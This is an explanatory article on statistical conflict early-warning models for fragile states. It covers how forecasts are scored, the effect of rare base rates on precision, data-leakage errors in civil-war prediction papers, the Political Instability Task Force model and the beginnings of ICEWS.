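# Forecasting the need for external intervention in fragile states: the track record of quantitative early-warning models

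## What the models forecast and how their record is scored

Conflict early-warning models are statistical systems that estimate how likely a country is to fall into civil war, lose its government, or see mass killing or large protests. Governments, the United Nations and universities have built them since the 1990s, hoping that early warnings will lead outsiders to act before a crisis begins. Much of the attention is on fragile states, whose governments struggle to keep order, provide services or remain legitimate. Several organisations publish differing lists of these states. External intervention is what outsiders do to prevent or limit a crisis, from mediation and aid to peacekeeping and military force.

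### The events

Systems differ in what they forecast. Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024), in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems*, found that the systems' key parameters varied considerably, although the countries at the top of the risk lists overlapped a good deal.

Some models forecast "political instability". The Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the US government set up in the 1990s, keeps a database of four kinds: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, mass killings of people for their ethnicity or politics, and "adverse regime changes", which include coups and non-violent slides into harsher rule. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses this database and pools the four kinds, because its models of each kind alone performed poorly. Other systems forecast a single kind of event,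 such as civil war, mass killing or street protest. VIEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), used to forecast the probability of at least 25 battle deaths in a country in a given month, as *ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) describes. Its newer forecasts give the number of deaths.

A model may forecast onsets, the start of new crises, or any violence, whether new or ongoing. The second task is much easier because wars tend to last, so a model can do well by forecasting violence in the same places as the year before. Someone hoping to prevent a war needs forecasts of onsets, but onsets are rare.

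The base rate, meaning the share of observed cases in which the event happens, depends on how the event is defined. Baillie and colleagues counted 109 onsets in 5,421 country-years (one country observed for one year) between 1976 and 2017, a base rate of 2.0%. With a different definition and different data, *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) has 662 instability events in 5,830 country-years, or 11.4%. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 77 countries, 40% of the total, had at least one conflict death in the twelve months to July 2025. The rate is lower when each observation covers a shorter period or a smaller area. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, note that the death count is zero in 87% of country-months and in as many as 99% of monthly observations for map squares about 55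 kilometres wide.

These systems forecast how likely a crisis is, not whether a country will need intervention. That need also depends on how much harm the crisis would do, whether outsiders could reduce that harm, and whether the country would manage without them. The historical data already reflect what mediators and peacekeepers did at the time, so a forecast of 10% is roughly the chance of a crisis given the usual amount of outside help, not the chance without any.

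The predictors are not a guide to action either. Variables that researchers identify as causes of war often have little predictive power, a finding that *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* credits to Ward and colleagues (2010). Commodity prices, for instance, matter a great deal in theories of why wars start but hardly help to forecast them. A variable can also be a useful predictor without being an established cause. Infant mortality is one of the three predictors in the model of Baillie and colleagues, who claim no causal link and say it probably stands in for something like basic security of life.

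Even so, they draw a conclusion about intervention that their two-year model can't support. The model gave the Central African Republic in 2002 a 30% chance of instability, and would have given it 3% had the country been a full democracy. It gave Côte d'Ivoire, an autocracy in 2000, a 10% chance, and would have given it 5% had it been a partial democracy. From this they conclude that encouraging some democracy in Côte d'Ivoire would be advantageous. But the model compares countries that already differ in many ways, and it contains no information about what happens when outsiders push a country from one category to another. Evidence on what intervention achieves has to come from elsewhere. *Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021) cites calculations that UN peacekeeping in all major wars would have averted 70% of them, but that estimate doesn't come from the forecasts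 discussed in the same article.

### The scores

A model usually puts out a probability for each country. To get a warning, the user picks a threshold and flags every country above it. Each country then lands in one of four boxes: a hit (flagged, and the event happened), a false alarm (flagged, no event), a miss (not flagged, but the event happened) or a correct rejection (not flagged, no event). Call the counts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in that order. Weather forecasters score storm warnings the same way, and Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, give the standard definitions:

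- Hit rate = *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of actual events that the model flagged. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- False-alarm rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of non-events that the model flagged.
- Precision = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of warnings that an event did follow.
- Base rate = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

A false-alarm rate of 5% means that one in twenty quiet countries got a warning. This is easy to confuse with precision, which is the share of warnings that were correct. If nearly all countries are quiet, most warnings can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

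All of these except the base rate change with the threshold. To judge a model without fixing one, researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, and measure the area under it, the AUC. The area has a handy meaning. Pair every event with every non-event, and score each pair 1 if the event got the higher probability, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

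AUC = (sum of the pair scores) / (number of events × number of non-events)

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen event above a randomly chosen non-event. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a model can have a good AUC even when most of its warnings are wrong. For this reason Baillie and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against hit rate. A model with no skill scores about the base rate on this measure. Their one-year model scored 0.108, which is low compared with the usual AUCs but about five times the score expected from guessing at a base rate of 2%.

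Neither area depends on the probabilities themselves, only on their order. Halve every probability and both stay exactly the same. Whether the numbers mean what they say is a matter of calibration. A model is calibrated if, for every probability *q* that it gives out,

share of cases with an event, among the cases given *q* = *q*

A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. To test this, researchers sort the forecasts into bins by predicted risk and compare the number of events predicted in each bin with the number that occurred. Baillie and colleagues used ten bins and found that predictions matched outcomes in most of them, but tended to be too high in the riskiest bins, which are the ones a policymaker would look at. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every country the average risk, say 2%, every year is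 well calibrated but doesn't show which countries are most likely to have a crisis.

The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × sum of (*p* − *y*)²

where *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the event comes and 0.81 if it does not.

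The Brier score needs care when events are rare. At a base rate of 2%, forecasting 2% for every country scores 0.0196, and forecasting zero for every country scores 0.0200. Both scores look very good and they are nearly the same, even though the 2% forecast has the correct average and the zero forecast rules out every war. A model's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with that of a simple rival forecast. The same arithmetic affects how models learn. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) points out that a general model tuned to minimise error is unlikely to predict an onset, because the reward for catching one is too small relative to the risk of being wrong.

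Forecasts of death counts need another measure, the continuous ranked probability score. It adds up the squared errors of the forecast probabilities of "no more than *k* deaths" for every *k* from zero upwards, where each squared error is the Brier score for that value of *k*.

### What a rare event does to a good model

Suppose a model covers 150 countries, has a hit rate of 80% and has a false-alarm rate of 20%. Suppose also that 3 of those countries have an onset each year, the 2% base rate that Baillie and colleagues found.

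Of the 3 countries with an onset, it flags 80%, or 2.4 in an average year. Of the 147 without one, it flags 20%, or 29.4. That makes about 32 warnings, of which 2 or 3 come true. Precision is 2.4 / 31.8, about 7.5%. The formula that Pic and colleagues give gets there directly from the rates:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

= (0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.016 / 0.212 ≈ 0.075

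More than nine in ten warnings are false. Still, a flagged country is nearly four times as likely as the average country to have an onset, and the roughly 118 unflagged countries each have a risk of about half a percent. The list might be quite good for deciding where analysts should read more closely, but it is far too inaccurate to justify sending peacekeepers to all 32 flagged countries.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly, does not show the problem. In this example it is 80% (2.4 hits plus 117.6 correct rejections, out of 150), close to the figure that made the Political Instability Task Force's model famous. A rule that never warns would classify 147 of the 150 cases correctly, for an accuracy of 98%.

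Precision is this low mainly because the event is rare. With the same two rates and the 11.4% base rate of the 2026 instability model, the formula gives a precision of 34%, which is higher only because the event is more common. Two systems with identical AUCs can therefore differ greatly in their usefulness, and comparing their precision is fair only if they forecast the same event.

A user who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold. The rows below assume that the model's risk scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for countries heading for an onset and one for the rest. The bell curves are spaced so that, as in the example, one threshold flags 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Such a model has an AUC of 0.88.

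| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Countries flagged | Onsets caught (of 3) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 92% | 40% | 62 | 2.8 | 4.5% |
| Low | 80% | 20% | 32 | 2.4 | 7.5% |
| Medium | 66% | 10% | 17 | 2.0 | 12% |
| High | 52% | 5% | 9 | 1.5 | 17% |
| Very high | 26% | 1% | 2 | 0.8 | 35% |

As the threshold rises, precision rises and the hit rate falls. The model misses three out of four onsets at the threshold where a third of its warnings are right. No threshold produces a list of warnings that is both short and complete; that requires a better model. Which row suits a given user depends on how harmful a missed war would be to them compared with a wasted response.

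### Past data and live forecasts

Most published scores come from retrospective tests, in which researchers fit the model on some years and check its forecasts against other years they held back. Researchers publish live forecasts, by contrast, before anyone knows the outcome. Retrospective tests are much quicker and give many more events to score, but they tend to overstate the model's accuracy.

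Part of the reason is innocent. The builders know how history went and cannot easily keep that knowledge out of their choice of predictors and definitions. Past data are also more complete than live data will be. A forecaster in the middle of a year has full figures only up to the year before, and some sources stop being updated. Baillie and colleagues had to leave out a measure of state-led discrimination, a predictor in two earlier models, because nobody had updated it since 2009. Conditions also change. Their one-year model, chosen on the years 1975 to 1999, fell from 0.108 on the precision-recall measure to 0.078 on 2000 to 2015. They are reasonably reassured that the lower score lies inside their 95% interval, but that interval is wide, running from 0.04 to 0.18, so this is a weak test.

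A worse problem is data leakage, where a model's training data or inputs contain information about the outcomes that a real forecaster could not have had. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and examined civil-war prediction in detail. Several papers on civil war had reported that machine-learning models such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, vastly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers and narrowed them to the 12 that forecast civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. They found errors in four of the 12, which were the only four that claimed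 machine learning outperformed logistic regression.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a 2022 preprint by Kapoor and Narayanan, explains each error. The most instructive is in a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. Over 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 predictors were missing for every country-year. To fill the gaps, they ran software on the training and test data together and let it use the outcome, war or peace, as one of its columns. The software therefore filled each gap with a value typical of that row's outcome, and the random forest could infer the outcome from the filled-in values. Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect with simulated data. The more real values they deleted before filling the gaps, the more accurate the model appeared.

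Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the filled-in dataset and inherited the fault. Once Kapoor and Narayanan had filled the gaps properly, the AUCs came out like this:

| Paper | Machine-learning model, reported | Corrected | Older logistic model, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
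| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues in 2019, had a simpler fault. Some of its predictors restated the outcome, including a column that recorded whether a war had started. The paper reported 99.0% accuracy for its best models, against 86.1% for a rule that always predicts peace. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a stronger benchmark, which predicts the same outcome as last year. It was 97.5% accurate, and none of the models beat it once the fault was corrected.

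After correction, the claimed gains from machine learning vanished, or shrank to a hundredth of a point of AUC in Wang's case. The evidence for an advantage on the yearly country statistics these papers used was therefore an artefact, which could be found only by examining the code, not by reading the papers. This does not rule out that machine learning could help with other targets or richer data, such as news text. The corrected numbers are also not a measure of true skill, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn against reading them that way where 95% of a test set is missing values.

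The other weakness is the small number of events in the test data. Nine of the twelve papers compared models without giving a significance test or margin of error. One of them, by Blair and Sambanis in 2020, had only 11 onsets in its test data. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95, which ranges from mediocre to excellent. The model was not significantly better than the alternatives in the same paper.

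New models continue to score highly on past data. The 2026 instability model with the 11.4% base rate, a random forest, has an AUC of 0.95 on data for 2000 to 2023. That score alone doesn't indicate leakage. But it is an AUC calculated on past data for a fairly common event, so it doesn't show how many of the model's warnings about new crises would be right.

Few live records are long enough to settle such questions. One of the best is for a PRIO model whose forecasts, published in 2011, cover every country up to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* reports an AUC of 0.937 for a retrospective test on 2007 to 2009. According to PRIO's *Conflict Prediction* page, the model caught 63% of conflicts in that test with a false-alarm rate of 3.0% at a threshold of 50%, and 79% with a rate of 8.5% at a threshold of 30%. Nygård and colleagues later checked the published forecasts against what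 happened from 2010 to 2018. The model had caught 30% of wars with 0.6% false alarms at the 50% threshold, and nearly 70% with 3.5% at the 30% threshold. It missed Libya and Syria in 2011 but caught Burkina Faso in 2015. These figures include wars already under way, so they are a weak measure of how well the model predicts new ones, and Nygård and colleagues concede that it often predicts that a war will come but not when.

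When the model was used live, the hit rate at the 50% threshold halved, and false alarms fell even more steeply. Under the bell-curve assumption from the earlier example, the distance between the war and no-war curves was about 2.2 standard deviations in the retrospective test and between 2.0 and 2.3 live. The model seems to have ranked countries about as well as before, but its probabilities were too low. A government that had set its trigger at 50% based on the retrospective test would have expected to catch nearly two in three wars but would have caught fewer than one in three.

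Models sometimes forecast about as well in live use as in retrospective tests. Hegre, Bell and colleagues found that the VIEWS forecasts published from July 2018 to December 2019 were roughly as good as those in the system's earlier retrospective test, at every horizon they could check. The forecasts extended at most 18 months ahead and covered Africa, where the researchers describe the pattern of conflict as remarkably stable. Such stability also favours simple rules. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues report that in a later VIEWS competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths, most entries scored worse on common measures than a benchmark that always predicted no change.

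## The Political Instability Task Force model

One of the oldest and best-documented systems began in 1994, when US Vice President Al Gore asked for research on why states fail. A group of academics took up the work as consultants to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), under the name State Failure Task Force. Their first report, in 1995, described state failure as "a new term for a type of serious political crisis" and gave Somalia, Bosnia, Liberia and Afghanistan as examples. *Top 5 reasons why "failed state" is a failed concept*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, objects that all four cases involved civil war, so "state failure" often just meant war. The group later became the Political Instability Task Force, still with CIA funding. The newer name better fits its list of events, which also includes coups and other losses of democracy in states that have not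 collapsed.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, counted 1,231 variables in the early task force's dataset, though many were recoded versions of others. The dataset left out countries with fewer than half a million people and, at the US government's insistence, the United States. King (2005), in *State Failure*, a blog post written just after Hurricane Katrina, remarked that New Orleans that week met the task force's definition of state failure, and doubted that either the task force's model or his own could have forecast it.

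### What counts as instability

The version of the model that most later work refers to dates from 2010. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, define its events as follows:

- A civil war, whether ethnic or revolutionary, involves state forces and kills at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It starts in the first year with 100 deaths.
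- An adverse regime change is usually a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity scale, which rates countries on 21 points from autocracy to democracy. The collapse of central authority, a radical revolution (Iran in 1979) and the contested break-up of a state (Yugoslavia in 1991) also count. Peaceful moves to democracy don't.
- A genocide or politicide is a sustained effort by a state or its agents to destroy an ethnic or other communal group, or a group of political opponents.

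These events tend to occur together, so Goldstone and colleagues merge any that overlap or follow each other within five years into a single episode. That gives 141 episodes from 1955 to 2003 in about 7,500 country-years, a base rate of 1.9%. Of these, 71 combine several kinds of event, 44 are regime changes alone, 25 are wars alone and one is a politicide. The list extends beyond fragile states to include France, for a regime change in 1958, and the United Kingdom, for an ethnic war beginning in 1971.

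The model forecasts only the start of a merged episode, so it makes no forecast for a country already in one. None of the four crises on which the task force based its first definition is an onset in the 1990s in the 2010 data. Somalia's episode starts in 1988, Liberia's in 1985 and Afghanistan's in 1978, and the analysis drops Bosnia because its war began when the state was new. Rwanda's genocide of 1994 is not an onset either, because it falls inside an episode that began with the war of October 1990. It therefore counts as neither a success nor a failure for the model. A government already involved in a country at war needs a different forecast to judge the risk of something much worse.

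### The early probabilities and their correction

State failures are rare and data are laborious to collect, so the task force borrowed the case-control design from medicine. It took every failure on record but only a random sample of the country-years without one. This method is sound, but it makes failure look far more common than it is. If a quarter of the sample consists of failures, a model fitted to it will produce probabilities that average 25%, when the true average is below 2%.

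The repair is simple for logistic regression, the method the task force used. Write *s* for the share of failures in the sample, τ for their share in the real world, and turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). Then

corrected odds = reported odds × [τ / (1 − τ)] ÷ [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

In the first independent scholarly evaluation of the project, King and Zeng found that the task force had not made this correction. According to King, the task force had put the risk of failure at 0.72 for Brazil and 0.45 for Somalia, when the correct figures from the same model were 0.11 and 0.04. The correction lowers the odds of failure by a factor of about 20 in both cases.

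The correction multiplies every country's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change their order. Brazil still ranks above Somalia, which may lead a reader to question the ranking itself. But the uncorrected probabilities would have badly misled anyone deciding whether the danger justified acting, because a 72% chance of collapse calls for measures that an 11% chance may not.

The sampling also makes warnings look more reliable than they are. In a sample where one case in four is a failure, the model from the earlier example, with its 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate, would be right in 57% of its warnings instead of 7.5%.

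The task force used a cutoff, or warning threshold, of 0.26. King and Zeng calculated that 0.26 on the uncorrected scale is a true probability of about 0.016. Any cutoff implies a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a failure than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is *C* times as bad, the best rule is to warn whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + *C*), so a cutoff of 0.016 is right for someone who thinks a miss is 60 times as bad. The uncorrected scale had hidden this ratio. King and Zeng suggested that the task force may have had a ratio of 3 in mind, since that would give a cutoff of 0.25. They did not call 60 wrong, and noted that it might even be too low for people living in the countries at risk. The ratio needed to be chosen deliberately, and they proposed asking policymakers what ratio they would choose.

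King and Zeng also built a better forecasting model from the same data, which they considered the best and most carefully collected on the subject. They averaged 13 small neural networks, which can detect interactions between variables that the researcher hasn't specified. They also added predictors and filled gaps in the data by multiple imputation, which generates several plausible values for each missing one. The result beat the corrected task force model at every value of *C*, so no user would prefer the older model, however they weighed misses against false alarms. King and Zeng roughly ranked the correction for sampling as the most important improvement, followed by the neural networks, the averaging, the new predictors and the imputation.

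It is hard to say how much of the remaining gain would have remained in live use. The researchers chose the 13 networks partly through preliminary analyses, which always leaves some room for overfitting, and they called forecasting state failure "a highly uncertain endeavor". The errors that Kapoor and Narayanan later found in civil-war prediction are another reason to be cautious about claims that complex models predict better, though they do not show that this claim was false.

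### The 2010 model step by step

Goldstone and colleagues kept the case-control design. For each of the 117 onsets with usable data, they randomly selected three control countries from the same region and year that had stayed stable. If an African country had an onset in 1969, the controls were three countries in sub-Saharan Africa with no instability from 1965 to 1971. The data for all four came from 1967, two years before the onset. The model thus has to identify which of four countries in the same region, all stable in 1967, would have an onset in 1969. Goldstone and colleagues drew three separate sets of controls and tested each candidate model on all of them.

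They fitted the model by conditional logistic regression. Each country gets a score, the sum of its variables multiplied by their coefficients, and within each group of four

chance that country *i* is the one with the onset = exp(score of *i*) / (sum of exp(score) over all four)

The procedure picks the coefficients that make the actual onsets most likely. Anything the four countries share, such as the end of the Cold War or their region's general poverty, cancels out of the fraction.

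The researchers tried a large number of variables and kept four, of which the most powerful is regime type. Earlier studies usually placed countries on a line from autocracy to democracy, which grouped very different governments together in the middle. Goldstone and colleagues instead sorted regimes into five types by how openly a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can compete in politics, two components of the Polity scale.

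| Regime type | Meaning | Odds of an onset, relative to full autocracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | No real contest for the top office and little or no free participation, as in North Korea or Saudi Arabia | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | Competitive elections with tightly controlled participation, as in apartheid South Africa, or wider participation without a real contest for the top office, as in Jordan | 6.4 (2.5 to 16) |
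| Partial democracy without factionalism | A contested top office and no effective repression, but flawed elections or weakly established participation | 6.2 (2.2 to 18) |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | The same, with polarised blocs in winner-take-all competition, as in Thailand before the 2006 coup | 37 (13.5 to 101) |
| Full democracy | Free and fair elections with open, well-established participation, as in Costa Rica | 2.7 (0.7 to 10) |

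The second variable is infant mortality, relative to the world average in the same year. A country at the 75th percentile has nearly seven times the odds of one at the 25th. The third is whether at least four bordering states have major civil or ethnic conflicts. This multiplies the odds by 22, but the confidence interval runs from 3 to 142 because only 11 onsets happened in countries with that many neighbors in conflict. The last is whether the state severely discriminates against a minority, politically or economically. Such discrimination roughly triples the odds of civil war but has no significant link with regime change. These effects multiply, so a factional partial democracy that discriminates against a minority has about 70 times the odds of a full autocracy that doesn't, other things being equal.

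The political scientist James Vreeland objected to the regime variable because Polity's coders consider low-level violence, such as intimidation at elections, when they call a country factional. The model might therefore partly be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of protest and violence to the model, which hardly changed the coefficients for regime type. That is a decent answer, and the objection matters less for forecasting, since low-level violence that is visible two years ahead is still a warning.

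 Hindsight is a more serious worry about the regime variable, since coders may have judged some of these cases knowing what came next.

Most of the commonly cited risk factors, including income, inequality, urbanisation, ethnic diversity and oil exports, added nothing significant once the model included the four variables. Goldstone and colleagues also compared their model with the variables in James Fearon and David Laitin's 2003 study of civil war, which include income, population and mountainous terrain. On the same data, those variables correctly classified 71% of onsets and 71% of controls, compared with 82% of each for the four-variable model. Fearon and Laitin had set out to explain civil wars, not to forecast every kind of instability, but the gap was about as large for civil wars alone.

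The model's accuracy varies surprisingly little with lead time. It is slightly higher with a one-year lead and still 75% with a four-year lead, which suggests that the model detects lasting vulnerability rather than the approach of a particular crisis.

### What "over 80% accuracy" means

Goldstone and colleagues set their cutoff so that the share of onsets the model misses is as close as possible to the share of stable cases it wrongly flags. In the control set with median accuracy, the model correctly classified 80.3% of onsets and 81.8% of controls. "Over 80% accuracy" therefore means that the model catches about 80% of onsets and wrongly flags just under 20% of stable cases, not that 80% of its warnings come true.

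A more demanding test covered the whole world. Goldstone and colleagues imagined an analyst who, each year from 1995 to 2004, fits the model to earlier data only, ranks every eligible country and flags the top fifth. Over the ten years the results were:

| | Onset | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

The model flagged about 25 countries a year, of which roughly two had an onset. Its hit rate was 86% and its precision 7%, close to what the base-rate arithmetic predicts. The ranking is still very informative, since a flagged country had a 7% chance of an onset, compared with 0.3% for an unflagged one. Flagging only the top tenth would have halved the list to about 12 countries a year and caught 14 of the 21 onsets, with a precision of 11%.

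The model's 81% accuracy on stable cases is weaker evidence of skill than its 86% accuracy on onsets. Onsets are so rare that any list of a fifth of the world's countries, even one chosen at random, would classify about 80% of the stable ones correctly. A random list would have caught only about four onsets, while the model caught 18.

Many of the false alarms may also be early warnings, because a country counts as a hit only if its onset comes in the exact year of the forecast. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half the countries entering the highest tenth of risk have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. These figures are roughly consistent with the yearly risk of 11%, which compounds to about 45% if it persists for five years. The five-year figure is relevant to slow programmes, such as building up a mediation team or reforming a police force, but is of little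 use for moving troops.

Nine of the 21 onsets involved only a regime change, without a war, including those in Belarus in 1995 and Zambia in 1996. Outsiders might well want to respond to such changes, but they would be unlikely to send peacekeepers.

The test was also only partly blind. The coefficients were estimated without later data, as an analyst in 1994 would have had to do, but the researchers had chosen the four variables and the five regime types using data up to 2003. Those data included 17 of the 21 onsets. The model put three of the four new onsets in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four events are too few to establish much.

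By this stage the task force's researchers had addressed King and Zeng's main objection. They state that the raw scores from the matched sample are not risks, and apply the correction for sampling before ranking countries by estimated risk. They also tested the model on all countries, not just the sample. King and Zeng had not objected to the case-control design, and the researchers cite their recommendation of it for rare events.

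King and Zeng had ranked neural networks as their second most important improvement, but Goldstone and colleagues tried them and found no substantial gain. Both teams may be right. Goldstone and colleagues sorted regimes into five types, which builds in by hand the kind of irregular pattern a neural network would otherwise have to find, so a network may have had little to add.

The cutoff is still open to King and Zeng's criticism, because equalizing the error rates is a convention that doesn't consider how bad each kind of error is. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, equal error rates put the cutoff where a country's risk equals the base rate. With 21 onsets in 1,246 country-years, that cutoff is right for someone who considers a miss 58 times as bad as a false alarm, almost the same ratio that King and Zeng found implicit in the earlier model.

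### Accuracy before and after the test decade

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues reassessed the 2010 model across different periods. Its predictive power varied substantially, peaking in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it. It performed relatively poorly in the more recent period. The published 86% figure therefore comes from the model's best years, which readers in 2010 could not have known.

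The most obvious possible explanation is the wave of Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 and reached Egypt, Libya and Syria within about three months. The uprisings were hard to predict with any structural model, meaning one that relies on slow-changing features of a country such as its institutions and level of development. The 2010 model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of all regime types, and the uprisings struck autocracies. It also could not account for revolt spreading from one country to the next, because its only variable for trouble nearby requires armed conflict in four bordering states two years earlier. The PRIO model, which also uses slow-changing data, missed the 2011 wars in Libya and Syria as well.

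Bowlsby and colleagues found that the decline was not simply due to the uprisings. They also found similar problems in the PRIO model of armed conflict and in a model for forecasting nonviolent uprisings that Chenoweth had published with Jay Ulfelder in 2017. Ulfelder had also worked on the 2010 model, so neither his model with Chenoweth nor the 2010 model was re-tested entirely by outsiders. The PRIO result is somewhat at odds with that model's live forecasts, which ranked countries about as well from 2010 to 2018 as the model had in its retrospective test. But the retrospective test covered only 2007 to 2009, so the comparison can't show whether the model had done better in earlier periods.

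Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the drivers of instability change over time. This is plausible, but a shift in the mix of onsets towards civil wars would have lowered the 2010 model's accuracy even if every cause had kept the same effect. The model works best on the failure of democracies. It classified 88% of regime changes correctly, against 80% of civil wars. The decade after the Cold War had many new and half-formed democracies, and regime changes alone made up nine of the 21 onsets in 1995–2004 (43%), compared with 31% of all episodes from 1955 to 2003.

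Chance could also account for some of the decline. With 21 events, a hit rate of 86% has a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 95%. A model with a constant true hit rate of 80% would catch 18 or more of 21 onsets in 37% of decades, and 14 or fewer in 11%. The hit rate could therefore fall from 86% to 67% between one decade and the next without the model getting any worse. The uprisings add to the uncertainty, because several onsets with a common origin are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

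The way the researchers chose the model is also a good explanation for a drop in accuracy after 2004. They tried many variables and kept those that worked best on data up to 2003, and a model selected this way will nearly always do worse on years outside that data. This doesn't explain why accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, because the researchers had used the earlier decades in the same way. Explaining the peak requires either a real change in what drives instability or luck.

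The changing-causes explanation seems the strongest of these, mainly because three models of different events had similar problems. That support is weaker than it sounds, since the models cover overlapping years and rely on much the same kind of slow-moving data. Bowlsby and colleagues also conclude that predictive success is not good evidence for a particular account of causes. This bears directly on the advice in the 2010 article. Goldstone and colleagues hoped that outsiders and reformers could do more about political institutions than about mountains or poverty, but warned that a country moving from autocracy to democracy may pass through the factional type, the most dangerous of the five. The warning is reasonable, but it depends on a pattern that may be partly specific to the period studied.

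With about two onsets a year, a government using such a model would need most of a decade to distinguish a real fall in the model's hit rate from a run of bad luck.

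## ICEWS, the US military's crisis forecasts

The task force's four variables change slowly, so its model can identify a vulnerable country but not the month when trouble is close. In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, began the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) to do better on timing. ICEWS added a running count, taken from news reports, of what governments, rebels and protesters were doing. Schrodt (2013), in *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict*, puts its funding at $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and calls it the largest quantitative project on conflict since the 1970s. Schrodt developed the software that much of this work used, so he is not a neutral source.

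ICEWS was intended for the staffs of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in each part of the world. According to Ward (2012), the system at first covered about two dozen countries in the Pacific. Lockheed Martin (2007), which won a $1.3 million contract for the first 15 months, promised forecasts that were more than 80% accurate.

Those forecasts concerned five kinds of crisis, which Schrodt lists as follows:

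- A domestic political crisis is significant opposition to the government that falls short of rebellion or insurgency, such as disruptive strikes or violent clashes between two factions' supporters.
- A rebellion is organised opposition that seeks autonomy or independence.
- An insurgency is organised opposition that seeks to overthrow the central government.
- Ethnic or religious violence takes place between groups and isn't aimed specifically at the government.
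- An international crisis is a conflict between states, or tension that could lead to one.

Words like "significant" leave a lot to the judgment of the person who decides afterwards whether a crisis took place. The *ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set* has a later, somewhat tighter version of the definitions. For instance, it requires a rebellion to be violent and substantially armed.

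### From news reports to a forecast

ICEWS starts by turning news into data. For the first phase, software read the opening four sentences of 8 million stories from 25 news sources, about 26 million sentences in all, and extracted 3 million events. An event is a record of who did what to whom, and when. If a story reported that police in Bangkok fired on demonstrators, the software would record the police as the source, an armed attack as the action and the demonstrators as the target. It identifies these by looking up names and verb phrases in long dictionaries. Nobody has to read the stories, so the data are cheap to produce and can be nearly up to date.

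Next the system adds up the events for each country and month. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) describes the main groupings, which separate words from deeds and cooperation from conflict. An appeal or a consultation counts as verbal cooperation, and a threat or a public demand as verbal conflict. The system counts events within the government separately from those between the government and dissidents. Researchers can also average the counts over a country's neighbours to detect unrest that may spread.

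Such counts depend on how much was reported as well as on what happened. News archives from the 1990s hold far fewer stories than later ones, so that decade looks calmer than it was. Beger and Ward's group later tried to correct for this by including the total number of events recorded each month in its models, but conceded that the correction was probably inadequate.

Several models then use the counts, along with slower-changing data such as child mortality and regime type. Some are regressions, and others are agent-based models, which simulate the behaviour of many individuals or groups. Finally, the system merges their forecasts into one for each country and type of crisis. *ICEWS Publications*, a list of the project's papers, describes doing this with a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities.

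### The opening competition

In the first phase, several contractors built competing systems, and DARPA scored them on data held back from the models. Sean O'Brien, the programme's manager, described the results in a 2010 article, *Crisis Early Warning and Decision Support*. Schrodt, who cites the article, gives the benchmarks for quarterly forecasts of 2005 and 2006 as 80% accuracy, 75% precision and 80% recall (the hit rate).

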